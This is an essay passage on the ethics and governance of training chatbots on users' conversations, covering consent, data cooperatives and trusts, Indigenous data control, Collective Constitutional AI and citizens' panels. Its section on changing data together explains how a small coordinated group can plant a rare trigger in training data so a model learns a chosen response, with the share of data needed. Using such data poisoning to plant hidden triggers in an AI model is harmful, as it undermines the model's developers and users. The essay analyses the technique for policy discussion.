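Even if contributors' consent isn't enough, a company can't reasonably be required to get consent from everyone a model affects. It couldn't find them all, and one person among hundreds of millions could block a safer model. Blocking the model would also affect people who hadn't agreed to block it. If Marta's log would have helped a chatbot stop mistaking medicine questions for overdose planning, then leaving it out affects the next patient who gets a false alarm.

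The argument shows that contributors' consent falls short, but something other than more consent could fill the gap. Barocas and Nissenbaum point to medicine, where a patient signs a consent form only after experts and an ethics board have judged that the likely benefits justify the risks. The patient's consent protects their own claims, but it doesn't have to settle whether the study should happen at all. Uses of online data have often had no check other than consent.

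On this view, a company should still ask Marta, because the letter is about her. It should protect her son by removing details that identify him and refusing to use the model against people like him, and protect future users by testing the model for deception and manipulation before release. None of these measures gives any single person a veto, although someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

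### Do people who benefit owe a contribution?

Some philosophers would instead ask what entitles people to refuse. In 2005 John Harris argued that people have a moral duty to support medical research, including by taking part in it, when the research is worthwhile and the burden is reasonable. One of his reasons is that research prevents serious harm. Another is fairness. Everyone who takes a modern medicine benefits from past study participants, so someone who accepts the medicine but always refuses to take part in research is a free rider.

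In 2013, Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues argued more narrowly that patients in a "learning" health system, which constantly studies ordinary care to improve it, have an obligation to contribute to that learning. The obligation would mostly cover activities that add little or no burden, such as studying records with privacy safeguards, and wouldn't require anyone to join a risky trial.

The fairness argument is somewhat persuasive for chatbots. If Marta gets better advice because other kidney patients shared their chats, it seems a little unfair for her to always refuse to share any of hers. Sharing a log takes her no extra time, unlike giving a blood sample. Her refusal can also make the chatbot worse for other people like her.

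But a duty to contribute is easiest to defend when the benefits are public. Medical research usually adds to knowledge that any doctor can use, whereas a chatbot company keeps its model and can charge for it. Critics of Harris, such as Sandra Shapshay and Kenneth Pimple, also argued that helping research is an "imperfect" duty, like giving to charity, which leaves people free to choose how and when to fulfil it. Marta could fulfil this duty by donating a few chats to a public dataset while keeping her hospital letter private.

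Even if Marta did have a duty to share her conversations for training, the company wouldn't be entitled to take them without her consent. If she ought to give to charity, the charity still can't take money from her account just because she never told it not to. Her duty to share also couldn't settle what the company owes her son, who might not use the chatbot at all.

The case for a duty looks strongest when refusing leaves a decision to an unrepresentative few. In the flattery example, the 5% of users who rated replies decided for everyone else. If slightly more than another 10% of users, drawn evenly from the rest, had also rated replies, the ratings would have turned against flattery. A user who hates being flattered therefore has a decent reason to rate replies, for others' sake as well as her own. But the company could find out what its users want without millions of new contributors,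 by paying a random sample of 1,000 users to compare some invented conversations. If nearly all of them took part, it would know the answer to within about three percentage points without reading anyone's chats.

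## Collective ways of deciding

A chatbot company could survey 1,000 users to learn what people want, but the company would still decide what to do about it. Collective arrangements give a group some of that power. For example, users might let a cooperative manage their chats, or a panel of ordinary people might decide which uses of everyone's chats are acceptable.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What they can stop | How a person leaves |
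|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Members, by vote | Uses of the data that the cooperative holds | Resigns and takes her data out |
| Data union | Negotiators acting for members | A deal on bad terms | Quits, though existing deals may continue |
| Data trust | Trustees with a legal duty to contributors | Uses that go against contributors' interests | Moves to another trust, if the rules allow it |
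| Community control | The community's own institutions | Uses outside the community's licence | With difficulty, since nobody can resign from a language |
| Group consent | A governing council and each participant | The whole study | Refuses personally, even if the council agreed |
| Public panel | People chosen to represent the public | Often nothing, because most panels only advise | Opts out personally, if the organisers allow it |

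### Cooperatives and unions

Data cooperatives and data unions both pool people's data. According to *Data Cooperatives* (2025), a union negotiates with outsiders for better pay or privacy, while a cooperative's members govern the data among themselves.

MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data, is a working example. People store their records on its platform and decide case by case whether to share them with researchers. An ethics board elected by the members reviews researchers' requests. Members also choose the board of directors and can change the cooperative's rules at a general assembly, according to MIDATA's *Become a member*. Account holders don't have to become members, so some people whose data goes into research have no vote.

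MIDATA's *Research & Partners* describes the platform's projects so far. Patients in Bern recorded their weight and fitness after gastric bypass surgery and shared the results with their doctor. Patients with multiple sclerosis in Zurich used a tablet app to test the effect of treatments. These projects are small compared with training a chatbot, and each has a purpose patients can easily understand.

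In February 2026 Zoë Hitzig suggested in the New York Times that a trust or cooperative could control AI users' data in the same way. MIDATA's *My Data* quotes the article. MIDATA, however, controls access because it runs the platform. A chat cooperative could collect its members' exported histories, but the chatbot company would still have the originals. Members would also have to opt out at the company, and the cooperative could then act as a union by offering their chats back on agreed terms.

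Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, argue for collective bargaining over information, including records of people's chatbot use. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero and most of the value goes to whoever can gather and process it. An organisation representing a large group could demand limits on later uses, regular reports, or payment. But such an organisation might break competition law, which can treat sellers who agree on terms as a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to create a clear exemption.

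Workers provide the best evidence of what bargaining can win. In 2023, about 11,500 Hollywood writers went on strike for nearly five months. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) reports that their agreement barred studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from making writers use AI. But *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that the agreement left open whether studios could train models on writers' work.

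Even a strong union with a long strike didn't settle the question of AI training. Chatbot users are in a weaker position, because they have no shared workplace and a company can still train on the chats of everyone who doesn't join a collective effort.

### Trusts

A data trust requires less participation from its contributors. In 2019, Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed letting people place their data rights with a trustee legally bound to act in their interests. Several trusts would compete, so Marta could choose one that shared chats only with hospitals, and switch to another if it changed its policy. She wouldn't have to attend meetings, and she could sue the trustee for selling her letter to an insurer.

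The duty works well when contributors' interests are obvious, as they are with the insurer. It gives a trustee much less guidance when half the contributors want better medical answers and the other half want nobody to read their chats. It's unclear whether European law lets people hand over rights such as the right to withdraw consent.

Data trusts have been tested less than cooperatives. A British programme funded three pilots in 2021, including one for GP records, but these were early tests and don't show how a trustee would handle a negotiation with a large AI company.

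### Community control of a language

Te Hiku Media, a nonprofit Māori radio station in northern New Zealand, shows that a community can train its own language models when it holds the data from the start. In 2018 it asked people to record themselves reading Māori sentences, and about 2,500 people supplied more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) describes how the station bought its own computer to train the models while keeping control of the recordings. Its speech-to-text system is now more than 90% accurate, according to Something for the People's *Peter-Lucas Jones* (2025), a podcast interview with the station's chief executive.

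Te Hiku shares its tools under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, roughly "guardianship". The licence for one tool bans its use for surveillance and tracking. The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports that the licence covers all of Te Hiku's outside partnerships. Jones told a conference in 2025 that Māori would lose their identity as well as their language if they didn't control their own data (Harley, 2025, *Teaching the machines to speak*).

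This approach fits the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which an international group of Indigenous data experts published in 2019. Authority to control is the most demanding of these because it gives a people a say over data about them even when someone else collected it.

A licence binds only those who need the licensed data, though. OpenAI trained its Whisper speech model, released in 2022, on more than a thousand hours of Māori audio from the web, and Te Hiku objected publicly but couldn't stop it. A chatbot company already has its users' Māori conversations, so it can train on the language without Te Hiku's recordings, but it could still choose to ask a Māori body first.

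Te Hiku's authority also comes from the language and institutions its speakers shared before the dataset existed. Most chatbot users, such as people who ask the same chatbot about ibuprofen, have nothing comparable.

### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon, had such institutions, but researchers at Arizona State University relied mainly on individual consent. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* recounts that roughly 100 of the tribe's 650 members gave blood between 1990 and 1994, hoping the research might lead to a cure for diabetes, which was common in the tribe. In 2003 they learned that researchers had also used the samples for other studies.

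Those studies covered schizophrenia, migration and inbreeding, all highly taboo subjects for the Havasupai, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. A finding about inbreeding describes the whole tribe, including the roughly 550 people who never gave blood. A study of migration can also contradict a people's beliefs about its origins. No participant could have accepted those effects for the rest of the tribe.

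The university settled in April 2010, paying $700,000 to 41 members of the Havasupai tribe and agreeing to return the remaining samples. Couzin-Frankel (2010), in *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent*, reports that some members had signed individual consent forms allowing broad study. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, note that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent to future, unrelated research.

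Group consent would have required the Havasupai Tribe's government to approve each new research topic, with every participant still free to refuse. This protects people who never gave a sample, but it can also block research that other members want. After the settlement, some tribes wanted to stop cooperating with genetic researchers, according to *NAM: Havasupai Tribe takes control of genetic material* (2012). A member with a rare disease could then miss a study she would have joined.

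Chat logs can also reveal things about a group, such as how often people in one town ask about addiction. A company could reasonably ask a tribal council before publishing research on chats by the tribe's members, but most groups in a chat dataset, such as people with kidney disease, have no such council.

### Collective Constitutional AI

When no council exists, a company can ask a sample of the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public involvement in technology, asked the public about a model's rules of behaviour. The project built on Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution.

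The team recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region. It screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because earlier pilots that included them had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the team cut to 275 by removing duplicates and irrelevant or offensive ones.

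Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, one of 708 people and one of 386. (These add up to more than 1,002, so the published counts don't quite match.) To prevent the larger group from always winning, the researchers scored each statement by its agreement across both groups:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 95% of group A and 40% of group B like a rule, about 76% of all participants agree with it, but its score is only 0.38. The cut-off was 0.723, so a rule needed roughly 85% support in both groups. This scoring helps a minority that is large enough to form its own group. But if 30 people in group A hated a rule that everyone else supported, the rule would still score 0.96.

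The researchers turned the winning statements into a constitution with 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. About half the ideas overlapped. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

The team then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

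| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, on a chess-style rating scale | 6 | 8 (not significantly different) |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine measures | Higher on all nine measures |

On a second rating scale, people scored the Anthropic model 22 points higher, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The scale is labeled "harmlessness" in the text but "harmfulness" in the results table, so it's unclear which model did better. The public model's answers also matched those of each US political group slightly less closely, probably because it declined to give opinions more often.

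The experiment shows that a company can train a model on rules the public voted for without making it less capable. It doesn't establish that the model follows those rules, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of that. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet tested how closely such models follow a particular principle. Participants also voted without discussing the rules with each other.

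*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the method is a kind of majority rule. The scoring formula partly addresses this, but only for the two groups that Polis found. Participants also could not stop Anthropic from releasing a model or make the company use their rules. The project did have a modest effect, as Anthropic later added a principle from it on disability rights to Claude's constitution.

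### Panels that decide about data

OpenAI ran a similar exercise in August 2025, asking about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and changed some of its published rules. Like Anthropic's project, it dealt with model behaviour and didn't let participants decide which logs the company could use. The NHS workshops of 2025 came closer to a collective decision about data, since their members discussed the use of health records, but the members could only advise.

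Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose "consent assemblies" that would decide directly on uses of data. A regulator or other neutral body would choose members by lottery, balanced by demographics and attitudes to privacy. Members would hear from the company and independent experts, then accept a use, reject it, or accept it with conditions. A recommendation would need at least 75% support, and individuals could still opt out.

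In one imagined case, an AI start-up wants to buy photos that people uploaded to several platforms years ago, and an assembly decides whether to allow it. The assembly includes people who never used those platforms, because they may appear in someone else's photos. A separate panel of women and racialised people meets because AI systems have a history of harming these groups. The assembly refuses the sale, since nobody who uploaded a photo could have expected this use.

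Including non-users is the proposal's best feature, because it gives people like Marta's son a say. The 75% rule leaves some outcomes unsettled. If 60% of an assembly supported training on old chats, the assembly would make no recommendation, and the result would depend on whether the company could continue training on them in the meantime. An assembly's approval could also set a default for millions of people who had never heard of the assembly. This would repeat much of the problem with opt-out, although a better-informed group would be choosing the default.

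The proposal is speculative and untested. Kyi and colleagues admit that assemblies would take time, reduce individual control and give companies a new target for lobbying.

### Refusing together

Users can act without a company's invitation by holding a data strike, in which they withhold or delete data to make the company's product worse. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) simulated this using film ratings. They removed some users' ratings, retrained a recommendation system, and counted how many of the films people liked still came near the top of their lists.

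When 30% of the users in a dataset of 6,040 went on strike by withholding their data, the system lost 50.2% of the benefit of personalising its recommendations. On a dataset 20 times larger, it lost 37.0%. Most of that loss came from the strikers' own recommendations, which the system could no longer personalise. Users who kept sharing their data lost 25.4% of the benefit on the small dataset but only 4.2% on the large one.

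This is discouraging for chatbot users. A chatbot can still answer Marta's question about ibuprofen after she opts out, so the company mainly loses what her chats would have added to the shared model. If the film results carry over, a company with hundreds of millions of contributors could lose a third of them with little effect on its model. It could also pay people to write replacement chats.

A group with unusual needs has more leverage. When half of the under-18s in the film data went on strike, the other under-18s lost about nine times as much accuracy as everyone else, though both losses were below 0.3%. Speakers of a small language could probably make a chatbot worse in that language too, but this would harm other speakers most.

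A boycott, in which users leave altogether, puts more pressure on the company than a strike. A 30% boycott cut the share of successful recommendations from 77.4% to 53.9%, while a strike cut it only to 76.7%. Much of the boycott's effect, however, came from counting every boycotter's recommendations as failures. Users could also give their data to a competitor, which Vincent and Hecht (2021) call "conscious data contribution". For a chatbot user, that could mean opting out at one company and donating a few chats to an open dataset.

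### Changing the data together

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies people who keep contributing data but coordinate what they contribute. The group adds an unusual signal to its data and pairs it with the result it wants, so that the model learns to connect the two.

In the simplest version, where the model fits its data perfectly, a group of this size is enough:

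share needed = Δξ / (1 − S + Δξ)

S is the success rate the group wants, ξ is how often the signal appears in everyone else's data, and Δ measures how strongly that data favours a different result, up to a maximum of 1. A group that wants 90% success needs at most about 1% of the data if the signal appears in one in 1,000 ordinary examples, but could need 75% if it appears in 30% of them.

The team tested this on nearly 30,000 CVs from a freelancing website, using a model that predicted people's skills. The group inserted a rare dash every 20 words. When it could also change the skill labels, it reliably controlled the predictions with well under 0.5% of the dataset, or fewer than 125 CVs. When it could change only the text, it needed about 1% to 5%, depending on the skill, and often couldn't control the model's top prediction.

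For chat logs, the theory predicts that a small group could teach a model an odd response to a rare phrase. It predicts much less success for a group that wants a chatbot to stop flattering everyone, because flattery can come up in any conversation and the group would compete with everybody else's ratings. The CV model also differs from a chatbot in that it only chose labels and didn't write whole replies. Companies filter their logs too, and Meta's removal of near-duplicates could easily discard thousands of similar messages.

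*A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) points out that real campaigns tend to split into several groups with different strategies. *Sync or Sink* (2025) studies how noise and competing groups affect a campaign's success. Differential privacy could also hinder campaigns, since it limits how much any contributor can change the model. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) examines this conflict between protecting people's data and letting them use it as leverage.

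Getting people to join is another problem. In Hardt and colleagues' model, joining costs c, success is worth S, and people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit. A self-interested person joins only if S is greater than c / (1 − γ). If c is 0.05 and γ is 0.5, S has to exceed 0.1. If γ is 0.95, even complete success (S = 1) isn't enough. Everyone gets the same chatbot whether or not they joined the campaign, so γ is probably close to 1.

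Even a successful campaign might not be legitimate, because 0.5% of contributors could be deciding for everyone else.

### Who speaks for a billion people?

A 100-person assembly for a chatbot with a billion users would have one member for every 10 million users. That can be enough to judge a broad question, but small groups could easily be left out. If 1% of users had a particular illness, a simple lottery would select nobody with it about 37% of the time. Reserving places for small groups would help, but someone would have to decide which groups get them.

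The people who vote in elections might be the same enthusiasts who already leave ratings. Selecting participants by lottery avoids some of this problem, but people can decline the invitation, and those who distrust the company most may be the least willing to spend several weekends discussing its data policy.

A representative body therefore shouldn't be able to agree to training on behalf of someone who has refused. Marta never gave it authority over her hospital letter, and it doesn't gain that authority because 90% of an assembly is comfortable with sharing such letters. But the body can reasonably rule out a use that she might have accepted, because she loses little if the company can't train on her chat, and she can still donate a copy elsewhere.

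A majority has a better claim to decide matters of taste, such as a chatbot's default tone. But it shouldn't be able to approve deception or the exposure of a small group, which is a good reason to put some limits in law.

Regulating the model's behaviour would often protect people better than any vote about logs, because a rule against deceiving users, for example, covers everyone, wherever the training data came from. Vincent, Prewitt and Li reply that AI companies have a lot of political influence, regulators respond slowly, and governments struggle to coordinate across borders. These are real problems, but a union of chatbot users would face the same companies with less money than a regulator and no legal powers.

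Rules about a chatbot's behaviour also don't cover how its maker handles people's conversations. A company could make an honest chatbot and still let contractors read Marta's letter. A law can't easily settle whether chats about grief should train a commercial companion app, because reasonable people disagree and the answer may change. Panels seem most useful for questions like this.

### A combined design

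A workable system could give each decision to whoever has the best claim to make it. Marta would decide whether her own log is used for training by answering a yes-or-no question with no preselected answer. She would answer separately about uploaded files and about letting people read the log, and any "no" would be final.

A panel chosen by lottery would decide which uses the company may ask users to consent to. The panel would include people who don't use the chatbot, and a new use would be rejected without 75% support. Groups with special risks, such as teenagers, could have their own panels with the power to block uses of their chats. The company would write the limits the panel sets into its terms, so that a regulator could treat a breach as a broken promise.

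An outside auditor would check a sample of opt-outs, compare the training datasets with the permitted uses, and publish the results. The law would ban the worst model behaviour regardless of the panel's views.

Citizens' panels can be expensive. The French citizens' convention on climate, which had 150 members, cost more than €5 million. Ten panels at that price would cost a company with a billion users about five cents per user, but a single one could bankrupt a start-up. Kyi and colleagues suggest organising panels around a purpose instead of a company, which would let small developers share one. A shared panel would know less about how each developer handles its logs.

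An assembly's slow pace might bother companies more than its price. An assembly can take months, while Cursor can release a retrained model every five hours, so an assembly could approve only types of use, not individual training runs. Companies would also have to show outsiders how they train their models, which they now prefer to keep secret, and they would lose some useful data whenever an assembly refused a use.

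Users would also wait longer for some improvements, and a panel would sometimes block a use that most people wanted because support fell short of 75%. The company would supply much of the information that the panel relied on, so a badly run panel could give a weak programme an undeserved appearance of public approval.
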